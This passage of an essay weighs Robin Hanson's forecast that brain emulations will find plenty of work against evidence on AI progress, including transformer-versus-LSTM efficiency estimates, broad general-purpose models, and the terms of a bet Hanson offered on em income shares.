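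Hanson thinks it is "pretty crazy", though not impossible, that a single research team would find a few key insights and quickly build a system that beats everyone else's at almost everything. He says this would be far more sudden than any innovation in a long time. He also told AI Impacts that most of the value in what people, companies and nations know comes from many specific tools, and that he expects the same of intelligence.

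In response to his evidence from citations, the essay argues that citations are just as widely spread in mathematics and engineering, where sudden advances do happen. For example, Grigori Perelman announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, after it had gone unproved for about a century, and nobody had known how close a proof was.

A better test, which Hanson gave in the interview, is how much an AI system gains from a better architecture, or basic design. A 10 percent gain would hardly affect his forecast, but a 10-fold or 100-fold gain could suddenly put one team far ahead.

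Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with two architectures, the transformer, which today's language models use, and the older LSTM. They estimate that at the scale of computing typical in 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computing as a transformer to reach the same performance. They then extrapolated to 2023 and found that, on a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

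The extrapolation is long, since the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the transformer's advantage at only about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

A factor of 77 is in the range that Hanson said would matter, but it didn't put one team far ahead of the others. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the advantage was only 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and it grew as developers used more computing. Google had also published the design, so its competitors could use it. The innovation therefore led to fairly steady progress at several companies.

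This history supports Hanson's doubt that a single team will invent general AI, but it doesn't support his conclusion that ems will therefore probably have plenty of work left to do. Several companies can also develop general systems gradually, at about the same time. As one commenter at Overcoming Bias pointed out, ems have to compete with "regular progress in machine intelligence", which can overtake them without a sudden breakthrough.

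Today's models are already very broad. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, can write software, plan a newsletter business and control a simulated robot. Hanson expected brains to last partly because software came in so many different designs, each suited to different work. But general-purpose models are all built in much the same way, and he observed that technologies with a simple common core, such as asphalt, tend to dominate. By that rule, these models seem more likely to dominate than the varied software he had in mind.

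These models are still uneven. Fable 5.2 fails more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so cheap ems would find plenty of work if they arrived tomorrow. But human emulations are probably decades away, and they would find that much work only if software stayed this uneven until then.

### An 80 percent estimate and a bet

Hanson put the chance that his book would prove a useful guide at 80 percent, and was confident enough to offer a bet at even odds. A reader who asked what had raised the estimate from 5 percent in three years was told to take Hanson at his word about the theoretical arguments in the post.

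The bet would start when an em cost no more than the median human worker. Hanson would win if, within the next *D* doublings of the economy, there was a period when more than *X* percent of world income paid for em work, and his book was a useful guide to that period. He did not specify either number, but said in the comments that *D* would be less than 10.

One reader offered to bet that ems' total pay would always stay below 10 percent of GDP, counting as ems only copies of particular people that kept those people's memories and personalities. The reader expected AI to bring huge growth before ems arrived and thought ten more doublings might then take a long time, so they suggested limiting the bet to ten doublings or ten years, whichever was shorter. They also asked whether a loser who had been frozen after death would have to pay once revived.

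Hanson's 80 percent figure now looks much too high. Ems would have to be developed, become as cheap as human workers and then compete with software that might cost thousands of times less to run. The bet would test only the last step, because it doesn't start until ems are cheap.

Hanson could also win the bet even if conventional AI software had already replaced most workers, human and emulated. He wrote that his scenario would still be "pretty relevant" if ems earned only 10 percent of world income. If *X* were 9, he could win with ems earning 10 percent and software earning 80 percent.
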